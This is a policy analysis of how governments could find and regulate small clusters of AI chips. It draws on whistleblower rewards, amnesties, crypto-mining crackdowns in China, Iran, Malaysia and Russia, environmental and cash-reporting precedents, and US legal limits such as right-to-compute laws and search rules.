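Rewards can make insiders more likely to report violations. In the earlier example with 20 people, if rewards raised each person's yearly chance of reporting from 1% to 3%, the chance of exposure would rise from 18% to 46%. The usual model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's reward programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three people reported that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused its customers' money. The bank paid $415 million,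 and the informants received $83 million.

People who know about illegal chip exports already have a few ways to seek a reward. National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* lists a Justice Department pilot programme and lawsuits under the False Claims Act, neither of which is specific to chips. The Act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over fraud involving federal money.

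The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a programme at BIS to reward informants. Those whose original information led to a fine would receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, according to Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. BIS would have to open a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days and update the informant every 30 days. The bill would also give informants confidentiality and protection from retaliation. Fines would pay for the programme, with no new money from Congress.

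That deadline could be a problem for BIS, whose investigators already have more leads than they can handle. The extra reports would start at once, but money from fines arrives only after a case succeeds. A large reward also encourages people to send weak or malicious reports, which staff would still have to read.

The bill might do little about sales of small quantities of chips. Under the House version as introduced, summarised in policyrisk.com's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, informants would qualify for a reward only if the government collected a fine of more than $1 million. The maximum civil fine for one export violation is generally twice the value of the transaction, so an illegal sale of sixteen H100s for $500,000 would bring at most about $1 million. Someone who reported that sale might get nothing unless officials charged several violations. The House version makes foreigners eligible,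 which is important because much of the evidence about diverted chips is in other countries.

The bill is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate replaced the text of its own bill on 20 May, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), and wtfvote.us reports that it passed the new text without objection the same day. The full House does not appear to have voted since then. Eastland names three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed in December to attach to the annual defence bill, and this one is not among them. If the House does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

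Even if the bill passes, the programme will cover only violations of export law. An American who reported a neighbour's unregistered cluster would receive no reward, because the United States has no domestic compute limit for the neighbour to break.

### Amnesties, buybacks and voluntary registration

When a new rule takes effect, many owners will be in breach of it through no fault of their own. An amnesty would let them register or hand over their chips within a fixed period without punishment. Officials could then concentrate on the people who stayed hidden. But if governments repeated the amnesty every few years, owners would learn to wait for the next one.

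The most developed proposal for AI chips is the draft treaty's offer to buy chips or supply cheap electricity at monitored sites. Scher and colleagues rate such incentives very useful for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s but not for the largest ones, and think they could be a large part of the effort to gather chips within a country.

The offer of free electricity could be a strong incentive. Sixteen H100s running all year in their servers use about 179,000 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $23,000 at 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American businesses pay. An owner with a 5% yearly chance of a $200,000 fine has an expected penalty of $10,000 a year. Free electricity would therefore be worth more than twice as much to this owner as avoiding the fine, although the owner would have to pay for the move and give up some control of the machines.

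Buying the chips would be more expensive. At the price MIRI gives for 2025, a government would pay $5 billion for 10,000 clusters of sixteen H100s. The right price is also hard to set. If the government pays less than the market price, it will mostly receive chips that are obsolete or broken. If it pays more, dealers will buy chips to sell to the government. A buyback of gaming cards would be hard to justify at any price, since nearly all of them are in computers that will never train a large model.

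Payments and amnesties are likely to attract the least worrying owners. A university that learns it has one server too many will probably come forward, but a smuggler would also have to admit how the chips arrived. BIS faces this difficulty in asking companies to report their own past violations of the rules on remote access. An amnesty could cover the purchase of the chips as well as their possession, but competitors who had obeyed the rules could then fairly complain.

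Voluntary registration costs less and might suit owners below the limit. A register could give them proof that their chips were legal, which would help them resell or insure the machines. Scher and colleagues suggest another incentive, which is to bundle location tracking with security updates. Owners could decline the updates, but those who did so for privacy would have less secure computers, which hackers might then use without their knowledge.

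### Countries that do not take part

A country outside an agreement could host small users of its own and people who moved there to avoid the rules. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers can rent data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions to get round checks based on the location or shipment of hardware. MIRI worries that researchers would move abroad, and that members of an agreement would secretly sponsor work in unmonitored countries.

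Its plan would reward countries that join and penalize those that don't. Members would get access to shared computing facilities for approved uses, and richer countries would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Non-members could not buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and members would ban imports of non-members' AI services. Members would also forbid their citizens from assisting prohibited research anywhere in the world.

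MIRI expects the problem to shrink over time as chips in non-member countries wear out or become obsolete. Losing chips would affect large projects long before small ones, since a country with only 10,000 working H100s could still supply 625 clusters of sixteen. MIRI concedes that better algorithms developed outside the agreement might eventually cancel out the member countries' hardware advantage, but thinks this would take many years.

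The plan's stronger measures are for serious attempts to build superhuman AI. They escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware, and Scher and colleagues accept limited military strikes as a last resort. These measures would be unreasonable over two servers in a foreign university, so in practice members would have to ask the host government for help or pressure whoever supplied the chips.

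Countries that join but don't search carefully may be a more common problem than countries that refuse to join. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker, points out that the first nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied only on remote methods of verification, such as satellites and radar. That was possible because missiles and their launch sites are large. No government could use these methods to check whether another had found all its clusters of twenty or thirty chips. Scher and colleagues propose that foreign inspectors look at samples of sales records, which would give some assurance about recent purchases but little about older or second-hand chips.

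Small clusters would also remain if a country later left the agreement. The draft treaty requires a departing country to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to hand over or permanently disable every covered cluster. Owners could keep clusters at or below the limit, which are not covered.

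## Earlier cases of regulating many small users

Governments usually begin to regulate a harmful activity with its largest sources. If a few hundred factories cause most of the pollution, a few hundred permits cover most of it. The rest comes from thousands of smaller sources. Inspecting a small site takes nearly as long as inspecting a large one, so preventing the same amount of harm there tends to take more of inspectors' time. American waste and water law both started with the largest sources, but only waste law later covered many of the small ones.

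### Garages, dry cleaners and farms

The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) first hazardous-waste rules, written in 1980, exempted most firms that produced less than 1,000 kilograms of such waste a month. Congress lowered the limit to 100 kilograms in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984, and the EPA issued rules for the newly covered firms in 1986. By estimates at the time, the change added more than 100,000 firms, such as garages, dry cleaners and printers, to the about 15,000 large producers already covered. The firms below the old limit together produced less than 1% of the country's hazardous waste. Congress included some of them anyway because their waste often went into ordinary landfills and sewers.

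The newly regulated firms had lighter duties than the large ones. They needed an identification number, a licensed haulier and paperwork with each load, but they could store waste for 180 days instead of 90 and did not have to file the regular report on their waste output. There seems to be no reliable national figure for how many complied. For decades most small producers had to notify the EPA only once, so its records came to include many firms that had closed, moved or changed their waste output. In 2016 the agency required them to renew their notification every four years, starting in 2021.

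A compute register could copy the lighter duties and would need the regular renewals from the start. A garage has to hand its waste to a haulier every few months, which gives the authorities a second record to compare with the first. The compute register would lack this second record, because a server can stay in an office for years without anyone outside the firm handling it.

American water law mainly regulates large sources of pollution. The Clean Water Act of 1972 required factories and sewage works to get a permit for what they discharged through pipes. Most farms needed no permit, because rain washes fertiliser directly off their fields. In 1987 Congress offered the states money for programmes to reduce runoff, which rely mostly on grants and advice. Agriculture is now a leading cause of pollution in American rivers, and it supplies roughly 70% of the nitrogen and phosphorus that reach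 the Gulf of Mexico from the Mississippi basin. The main exception is again based on a threshold, as feedlots with at least 1,000 beef cattle can need a permit like a factory's.

The farm case also shows that small sources do not always cost more to control. Keeping a kilogram of fertiliser out of a river is often cheaper on a farm than at a sewage works that already treats its water well. But it is hard to prove which of nearly two million farms the fertiliser came from, and to persuade legislators to regulate farmers. Compute is closer to the waste case for now, since small owners hold at most a few per cent of the world's AI chips. If that share grew as large as agriculture's share of water pollution, a permanent exemption would be a much bigger mistake, and by then the exempt owners would be numerous enough to defend it.

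### How cryptocurrency mining resembles AI

Cryptocurrency mining is the closest precedent because it forced governments to look for computing hardware in homes, garages and offices. Bitcoin miners run machines that guess numbers until one machine finds a number the network accepts, and the winner receives new coins. Each guess is called a hash, and analysts measure mining in exahashes per second (EH/s), or 10¹⁸ guesses per second. Anyone can estimate the whole network's speed from the public record of winning guesses.

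Most Bitcoin machines can do only this one calculation, so they are useless for AI. Miners of Ethereum and some other currencies used ordinary graphics cards, which is why Nvidia tried its mining limiter. But both kinds of miner posed much the same problem for regulators as small AI users, because they could run a profitable business from a spare room.

### China's ban

China had about 75% of the world's Bitcoin mining in September 2020 and 46% in April 2021, according to TRT World's *US eclipses China as global hub for Bitcoin mining*. As Rauchs (2021) pointed out in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, its share was already falling when the government cracked down in June 2021. A notice in September 2021 forbade new mining projects and barred power generators from supplying miners. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) adds that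 Beijing would judge local governments' energy-saving record partly by whether they kept new projects out. Existing projects had to close gradually.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) estimates that China's share of world mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22.29% in September and was 21.11% in January 2022. The centre gets its figures from mining pools, groups of miners who share their winnings, and the pools infer each miner's country from the internet connection. The centre doubts that anyone could have rebuilt so much capacity in one month. Many miners had probably kept mining and hidden their location while the ban was new.

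The ban still had a large effect. The speed of the whole network fell to 57 EH/s in late June 2021, and most of the recovery over the following months was in other countries, above all the United States. But *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) estimates that China had 115 EH/s in June 2026, or 12.2% of the world total, which made it the third-largest mining country five years after the ban. That is almost three times the roughly 40 EH/s implied by the Cambridge share for January 2022. The number of machines has probably grown much less, because newer ones are far faster. The two sources also may not be fully comparable.

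Philpot, who works for Luxor, a company that sells services to miners, attributes part of a recent decline in Chinese mining to enforcement in the western region of Xinjiang. In October 2025, TheMinerMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reported rumours of police raids there and a Luxor estimate of 145 EH/s for the whole country. Chinese mining has since fallen by about a fifth, and the world total by about 9%. China's larger fall is consistent with Philpot's explanation, but the price of bitcoin also halved, and in the latest quarter Chinese mining shrank more slowly than the world total.

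Officials looked for the large miners first. In November 2021 the state planning commission said it would concentrate on industrial mining and on state-owned bodies, and that it was considering punitive electricity prices for people who mined on household rates, according to China Daily's *China to tighten virtual currency mining regulation*. The eastern province of Zhejiang had already begun to search its public institutions. CoinDesk's *China’s Zhejiang Busts GPU Mining Operation in Public Facilities* (2021) describes how investigators narrowed down the list:

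1. They screened 4,699 internet addresses that they suspected of mining.
2. They traced 184 of these to 77 public bodies.
3. They visited 20 of the bodies, which accounted for 119 of the addresses.

In 34 of the public bodies somebody had mined cryptocurrency deliberately, but in 32 others hackers had infected the computers to mine without the owners' knowledge, according to Forkast. The authorities stopped 68 machines and punished 48 people. An internet address led investigators to the right building but did not show whether anyone there was responsible. A search for computers used in a forbidden training run would have the same problem.

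A volunteer training network, like a mining pool, needs regular contact between its members, so its traffic might reveal it. But someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model on a single server doesn't have to use the internet at all. Bitcoin also has a public record of total activity, and outsiders could divide that world total among countries, which is how they knew that Chinese mining had survived. AI leaves no comparable record, so if a government banned small AI clusters and half of them carried on, it might never find out.

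### Iran's licences

Iran took the opposite approach and legalised mining in 2019, as India TV's *Crypto's 'secret route'* recounts. Miners needed a licence, and the government charged licensed miners much more for electricity than the subsidised price for homes and factories. Miners who got a licence therefore lost the cheap electricity that was the main reason for mining in Iran.

Few miners got a licence. Officials estimated that more than 95% of the country's 427,000 active machines were unlicensed and that these used over 1,400 megawatts around the clock, according to MEXC's *Iran Menyiapkan Rencana Penindakan Baru yang Menargetkan Penambangan Kripto Ilegal*. By that estimate, at most about 21,000 machines were legal. The estimate may be too high. Philpot puts all Iranian mining at about 9 EH/s before the war of 2026, which would mean the average machine ran at a tenth the speed of a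 recent model. Officials who have to explain blackouts have a reason to overcount illegal miners, but an estimate based on internet locations could easily miss miners who are hiding.

The power companies and the police did most of the searching. In Tehran province they found 104 illegal sites with 1,465 machines, an average of 14 per site. Many were in industrial premises, where power was cheapest and heavy use attracted less attention. The state utility also offered informants up to a million toman (about $24). Rewards were still on offer in June 2026 (Combs, 2026, *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn*).

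On 2 December 2026 the Iranian parliament approved tougher penalties for unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. Under the new article, offenders would pay two to four times the cost of the energy they used and lose their machines, and repeat offenders could go to prison, according to ПРАЙМ's *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026). Confiscation aside, a payment of four times the cost of the power deters a thief only if the chance of being caught is above one in four.

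Mining in Iran collapsed to about 2 EH/s after American and Israeli strikes damaged energy infrastructure in February 2026, not because of the authorities' efforts. Philpot expects any recovery to depend on repairs to the grid.

A licence for small AI clusters could fail for the same reason if it brought fees, inspections and delays but no benefit to the owner. But Iranian miners stayed out of the legal market to keep an electricity subsidy, whereas owners of AI clusters pay the same for electricity whether or not they register. Free registration that took ten minutes would probably achieve much higher compliance than Iran's licences, at least among owners with nothing to hide.

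### Malaysia's raids

Bitcoin mining is legal in Malaysia, but many miners steal the electricity. The national utility, Tenaga Nasional (TNB), found nearly 14,000 sites stealing power between 2020 and 2025. Recorded cases rose from 610 in 2018 to 2,397 in 2024, according to Antena 3's *Cum fură minerii ilegali de Bitcoin curent*. The thefts cost TNB roughly $1.1 billion over five years. In May 2026 a deputy energy minister put the current loss at RM700 million (about $170 million) a year, according to Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026).

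A typical case came to light in the southern state of Johor in July 2026. After gathering information together, police and TNB raided three houses and a shop, all rented, and found 71 machines whose grid connections bypassed the meters. Malay Mail's *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines* (2026) reports that the syndicate had taken about RM67,500 of electricity in a month and could make a monthly profit of RM80,000 to RM100,000. Police arrested three men, a manager and two technicians, who each earned about RM5,000 a month, and were still looking for others. The electricity law that police cited sets a maximum fine of RM100,000, about as much as the four sites could earn in a month, although a court can also impose up to five years in prison.

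Between 2022 and May 2026, Malaysian authorities carried out 3,049 raids, seized 75,578 mining machines and arrested 629 people, or about one person for every five raids, according to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). An operator who rents a house under somebody else's name and rarely visits may lose the machines but keep earlier profits. The deputy energy minister has warned landlords that they may be held responsible instead, and advised them to put electricity accounts in their tenants' names.

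These raids also suggest how small a site investigators can find. For comparison, sixteen H100s in their servers draw about 20 kilowatts. The Malaysian power figures in the table are based on an assumed 3.3 kilowatts per machine, which is typical of a recent Bitcoin miner.

| Where investigators looked | Sites | Machines | Machines per site | Power per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tehran province | 104 | 1,465 | 14 | 32 kW |
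| Malaysia, 2022 to May 2026 | 3,049 | 75,578 | 25 | About 82 kW |
| Johor, January 2025 to June 2026 | 16 | 158 | 10 | About 33 kW |
| Johor, raids of July 2026 | 4 | 71 | 18 | About 59 kW |

The average site was larger than a cluster at the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, but not enormously larger. A utility and a police force that want to find sites of 30 kilowatts can evidently find thousands of them. The averages don't show how many sites they miss, and smaller ones are presumably easier to miss.

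Utilities would have much less reason to look for AI users than for miners. TNB searches for miners because it loses money on them, but an AI laboratory that pays for its 20 kilowatts is a good customer. An H100's owner can easily afford the bill, because at the price American businesses pay for power, the chip in its server uses about 17 cents of electricity an hour and rents for about $2.

### Russia's register and household limit

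Russia's rules on cryptocurrency mining come closest to the graded duties that a government might apply to compute. Companies and sole traders that mine must join a state register. Private individuals who use no more than 6,000 kilowatt-hours a month can mine without registering, but they must still declare their earnings. Only 1,489 of about 50,000 miners had registered by early 2026, according to *Мы видим попытки замаскировать майнинг под обогрев курятника*, an interview by the Siberian news agency СИА with Andrei Kharitonov, head of the Irkutsk region's power supplier. The compliance rate could be higher than the 3% these figures suggest, because some of the unregistered miners may be individuals below the limit.

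Several regions also ban mining to protect their grids. Southern Irkutsk, which has some of the cheapest electricity in Russia, has done so since spring 2025. BFM.ru's *В Московском регионе и части Курской области запретят майнинг на шесть лет* (2026) reports that the government has since decided to ban mining for six years in the Moscow region and part of the Kursk region. Kharitonov says that the large legal farms moved away after the Irkutsk ban, while the illegal ones stayed in the same districts.

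His company keeps a map of nearly 8,000 places where it suspects illegal mining, and he believes the true number is considerably higher. Some owners have told the company that they were using the power to heat a chicken coop. Between 2019 and early 2026 the company brought 2,170 lawsuits over unpaid electricity charges, won 1,404 of them and recovered almost 700 million roubles, or about 500,000 roubles ($6,400) for each case won. Reports of unusual household consumption also go to the tax service and prosecutors, according to Парламентская газета's *В Центробанке призвали не заниматься домашним майнингом криптовалют* (2026).

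Kharitonov admits that two or three machines are hard to spot. The household limit of 6,000 kilowatt-hours a month happens to fall at about the same point. It averages 8.2 kilowatts, enough to run two machines and part of a third. Compliance with a much lower limit would have been hard to check.

Electricity prices seem to have worked better than the register. The Irkutsk region charges households more per unit of electricity as they use more, which removed much of the profit from mining at home. Many miners moved their machines to garages, where the higher rates did not apply. When the region extended the rates to garages in January 2026, some miners began to switch off their machines. Kharitonov thinks the rates helped but did not solve the problem, and he notes that mining had become less profitable anyway.

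The authorities have continued to add rules. A bill before parliament early in 2026 would make unregistered mining a crime if it earned more than 3.5 million roubles, with up to five years in prison for organised groups. In September the competition agency proposed to bar power companies from owning mining equipment, according to CNews' *Электростанциям и электросетям в России запретят владеть имуществом для майнинга криптовалют* (2026). Such a ban would stop the firms best placed to detect miners from mining themselves.

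An electricity limit for homes would work less well against AI than against mining. Miners lose income whenever a machine is idle, so they run their machines constantly, and the load shows up on a meter. A server with eight H100s would also break the Russian limit if it ran at full load all month, using about 7,400 kilowatt-hours. But someone who runs a downloaded model might use the server for three hours a day, and someone who trains one could pause whenever the household total got too high, which would make the training take about a quarter longer. Higher rates would hardly matter to either of them, because electricity is a small part of the cost.

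### Cash deposits and the crime of splitting them

American banks have had to report large cash transactions since the early 1970s. The law works much like a compute threshold, because a customer may deposit any amount but the bank must file a report if the day's total is above $10,000. The Treasury chose that figure in 1972, when it was worth almost $80,000 in today's money, and had not raised it by 2025. As inflation lowered the threshold's real value, the law covered more and more ordinary people, as a fixed hardware limit would if chips became cheaper.

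Banks filed about 20.8 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The GAO found in 2024 that law-enforcement agencies had looked up only about one in twenty. It also estimated that a threshold adjusted for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90%. Investigators rightly say they can't know in advance which report they will need, but that reasoning would justify almost any amount of reporting. A compute register with no cost limit could grow in the same way.

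People soon began to split their deposits to stay below $10,000. In 1986 Congress made this a separate crime, known as structuring, which applies even if the money is legal. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew that splitting deposits was against the law. Congress removed that requirement within the year, and prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant meant to avoid the report.

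Honest shopkeepers often make deposits that look like structuring. The owners of a family grocery in Michigan, for example, took cash to the bank before it reached $10,000 because their insurance covered no more than that. In January 2013 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized more than $35,000 from their account. It never charged them with a crime, and it dropped the case that November after they went to court. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of such seizures and found that the money was legal in about nine out of ten cases where it could establish the source. In 2019 Congress limited IRS seizures for structuring to money that comes from an illegal source or that the owner split up to hide another crime.

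A law against compute structuring could catch innocent people in the same way. A laboratory might rent chips in small batches because its grant pays out each quarter, or because the provider has only a few free at a time, and its bills would look like those of a customer hiding a large run. Cloud records could help distinguish the two, since they show when each job ran and whether it exchanged data with others, whereas a deposit slip shows only an amount. Lawmakers could also avoid the worst feature of the cash rules by punishing only those who split up a run that would have needed a permit as a whole, so that the laboratory could divide lawful work however it liked.

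## Rights, costs and the case for exempting small users

No government has yet made small users register or license AI chips, so nobody has measured what compliance would cost them. The burden would depend on how much hardware each group owns and how easily it could move its work elsewhere.

### Who would bear the burden

Most university researchers have access to little hardware. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 scientists at 35 institutions and found that only about a tenth could use H100s. A limit of sixteen H100s would not affect most of these scientists' own machines, but it could cover the shared clusters that many departments depend on. Academics also have little time for more paperwork. In a 2018 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of universities and funding agencies, American researchers with federal grants reported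 spending about 44% of their research time on administration.

Start-ups mostly rent their chips, and delays would affect them more than fees. A company that had reserved 100 H100s at $2 an hour each would pay $144,000 for them during a thirty-day wait for permission to train.

Open-source developers who adapt small models at home would stay under every proposed training threshold, but groups that train their own models might not. EleutherAI began in 2020 as volunteers on a chat server and became a legal organisation only in 2023. By then it had published a model with 20 billion parameters, which took about 6 × 10²² FLOP to train. That is six times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty requires approval, and EleutherAI would have had no legal entity to submit the application.

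The proposed hardware limits would not cover gamers, since one card is far below sixteen H100s, but they could cover rendering firms. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card for graphics as well as AI, has 96 gigabytes of memory, so fourteen of them in one building would exceed the treaty's memory limit. An animation studio that had never trained a model could therefore own a covered cluster, unless the treaty's annex, which has not yet been written, excluded such cards.

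Heavy users of ordinary computing could also attract suspicion by mistake. Ansari points out that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular modelling or financial calculations, and that no published study gives its rate of false alarms. Three weeks of film rendering would presumably also look much like AI training.

Users in poorer countries would have the fewest ways to comply. Oxford researchers counted only 32 countries with specialised AI data centres in 2025. Elsewhere, an owner required to keep servers at a monitored site might have to send them abroad and use them over a slow connection. Second-hand buyers would have trouble with a registry too, because an informal reseller may not provide an invoice or know where a server came from.

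### What compliance might cost

Official estimates exist only for other rules. BIS assumes that an export licence application takes about half an hour, which includes filling in the form but not finding out who owns the customer. For the EU's AI Act, the European Commission estimated in 2021 that a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The comparison is loose because the Act regulates how people use AI, not who owns chips. Costs on that scale would add 2% or 3% to the price of sixteen H100s but would be several times the price of a top gaming card.

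Moving to a monitored site would probably cost much more than the paperwork. CBRE, a property company, put the average asking rent in North American data centres at about $184 per kilowatt per month at the end of 2024. Two servers with sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts:

20 × $184 × 12 ≈ $44,000 a year.

Over five years that comes to $220,000, more than two-fifths of the cost of the chips, and small tenants usually pay more than the average. The owner would save on cooling and office space, and a government might subsidise the rent. Without a subsidy, the cost would hardly be modest for a university laboratory.

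Opponents of compute rules have not produced better numbers. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state lawmakers, warns that broad licensing could raise barriers to entry and slow software development, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). The warning is plausible, because a fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small firm's budget. Barkley and Chinault, who campaign for right-to-compute laws at the Abundance Institute, describe a hypothetical family that needs special approval for its home server. Their nearest real example is California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. They acknowledge that its thresholds were meant for the largest developers, but fear that it would have made lower thresholds easier to pass. The $10,000 cash report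 gives that fear some support, because it came to cover far more people as prices rose.

### Montana's right to compute

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) made Montana the first American state to limit such rules in advance. It requires state and local restrictions on owning or using computers for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The interest must be of the highest order, and the government must have no less restrictive way to achieve it.

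The Act has no general exception for safety. It lists four interests that count as compelling:

- making sure that AI-controlled critical infrastructure has a risk-management policy;
- dealing with fraud and deception;
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes;
- preventing nuisances from data centres.

The list is open-ended, and a court would very probably accept preventing a mass-casualty attack as a fifth item. The state would have more trouble proving that it needed a register of small clusters and that no lighter measure would be enough. A simple duty to notify the state might not be subject to the test at all, since the Act covers only measures that restrict the "common or intended use" of computers.

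Supporters of Montana's law sometimes describe its safety rules as stricter than they are. Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* says the law requires a shutdown mechanism and a yearly risk review. The enacted sections contain neither requirement. They require a company whose AI controls critical infrastructure to write a risk-management policy, but only after it has deployed the system.

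The Act does not override federal law, so it would not stop the most important proposals for small users, such as export controls, a national chip registry and a treaty that Congress put into effect. A later Montana legislature could also repeal it by an ordinary vote. Its scope is unclear because it refers to restrictions that infringe "citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A court could read this as covering every restriction on computers, or only those that would infringe such a right even without the Act.

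South Carolina and Ohio were still considering similar bills in spring 2026, when Barkley and Chinault listed Montana's right-to-compute law as the only one in force. The South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), filed that December, copies Montana's test and its four listed interests. The Ohio General Assembly's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* would also limit regulation and require risk policies for critical infrastructure. According to the Mackinac Center, the Ohio bill had received four committee hearings by March 2026, and opposing witnesses objected mainly to data centres' water use.

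New Hampshire's bill reached a Senate vote in May 2026 but went to further study and did not become law (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*, 2026). NetChoice, a technology trade group, welcomed the bill in its testimony because it would have imposed strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply to laws (*New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act*, 2026). The state's House had earlier rejected a constitutional amendment on the same subject.

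Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that critics think these laws mainly help large companies resist local control of data centres, and that Montana's text is nearly identical to ALEC's model bill. The Act's wording supports the criticism, since it gives the same protection to hardware of any size, from a gaming card to a 100-megawatt data centre. A legislature could protect small users more directly by exempting anyone with less than a stated amount of hardware.

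### Searches of homes and records

The US Constitution would restrict a search for small clusters most severely in homes. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that federal agents had conducted a search, and needed a warrant, when they pointed a thermal imager at a house in Oregon to look for heat from lamps used to grow cannabis. Servers in a garage also give off heat, so officials could not scan a street for them without a warrant.

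Inspectors would also need a warrant to enter a home if the occupant refused. Since *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), judges have been able to approve routine safety inspections under a reasonable plan for a whole area, without evidence against a particular household. A compute regulator might argue for the same treatment. Businesses have less privacy, but the Supreme Court has recognised only four industries whose premises inspectors may generally enter without a warrant: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. Congress could try to add AI computing, and a court would then have to decide whether the exception covers two servers in an accountant's office.

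Records held by a cloud provider are easier to get. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld banks' duty to report large transactions, and in 1976 it held that customers have no constitutional right to privacy in their bank's records. Those precedents could support automatic reports of large compute rentals. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the court made an exception for long-term records of where a person's phone has been. A bill for chip-hours reveals much less about someone's life than those location records do, so a subpoena would probably be enough to get it. Officials who wanted the customer's code or data would generally need a warrant.

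Providers also have rights that limit inspections. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. A law that let inspectors read a small cloud company's customer list on demand would probably fail for the same reason. Even if such lists were easy to obtain, they would leave out the privately held machines that a regulator of small users would most want to find.

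Electricity records are more contentious. For years, Sacramento's public utility searched its customers' smart-meter data and told police which homes used enough power to suggest cannabis growing. In November 2025 a California judge ruled that the programme broke a state privacy law because it involved searching the records of whole areas without suspicion of any particular person. Searching meter data for AI servers would work the same way. In the European Union, the Court of Justice has repeatedly ruled against laws that make telecoms companies keep everybody's traffic records in case the police need them later. A duty to log the traffic of every small cloud customer would invite a similar challenge.

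### Precedents for registering ordinary devices

The United States already registers one kind of consumer device on a large scale. In December 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration required hobbyists to register if they owned a drone heavier than 250 grams. Registration cost $5, lasted three years and covered all of an owner's drones. An appeals court cancelled the rule in May 2017 because Congress had forbidden the agency to make new rules for model aircraft, and Congress restored it that December. The dispute was about the agency's powers, not about a right to own drones, so it suggests that a cheap register could survive in court if Congress clearly authorised it. But the state has an obvious reason to know who owns drones, because they share the sky with passenger aircraft, and it has no such reason for home computers.

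Some countries register phones, which are general-purpose computers. Turkey blocks a phone bought abroad from its networks after about four months unless the owner registers it and pays a fee, which was more than $1,000 in 2025. The system works because a phone is of little use without a network, which a graphics card doesn't need.

Opponents of a computer registry would probably mention Romania, where the communist government made owners register their typewriters with the police in 1983 so that it could trace anonymous leaflets. No democracy appears to keep a register of who owns ordinary computers. A registry limited to data-centre chips would be much easier to defend, because most people will never own such a chip.

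### Does a low limit spare ordinary people?

MIRI argues for a low limit because, as Scher and colleagues write, nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and a threshold set too high could do enormous damage. They also want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because governments would otherwise have to control inference as well, which would intrude on far more people. On this view, regulating a few thousand laboratories strictly now could spare everyone much harsher rules later.

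The treaty's hardware rules spare ordinary people today, but they can keep doing so only if algorithms stop improving, so the treaty also restricts research. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. The plan therefore spares gamers by placing a heavier burden on scientists. A single invention could also undermine the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself. If a researcher outside the agreement made a similar advance, the limit would no longer work, and the drafters would already have objected on principle to monitoring the computers that had become dangerous.

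The argument from ignorance also doesn't favor any particular threshold. If not knowing where danger begins is a reason to prefer a limit of sixteen chips to one of a hundred, it is equally a reason to prefer four to sixteen. At some point the choice has to depend on the burden a limit imposes, and nobody has measured that burden for small users.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet policy at Georgia Tech, thinks the whole project is unrealistic. In *It's just distributed computing* (2025), he argues that AI is something networked computers in general can do, rather than a separate technology. He examines five proposals for governing AI and concludes that they would require control over data, computing power, networks and software together, which amounts to controlling all distributed computing. He would regulate particular applications instead.

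Mueller's argument is overstated for large clusters. Data-centre AI chips are a tiny share of all chips, and export controls have restricted them for four years without anyone having to supervise ordinary computing. His argument is stronger for small users. MIRI's treaty has rules on chips, network links, training methods and training data, so it covers all four of his elements. Its defenders can answer that these controls apply only above a threshold, but the strength of that answer depends on whether the threshold can stay where it is.

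Sara Hooker, an AI researcher then at the company Cohere, criticizes the use of compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is a model with 8 billion parameters that outperformed BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion. She recommends thresholds that are updated as the field changes and an index of risk that does not depend on compute alone.

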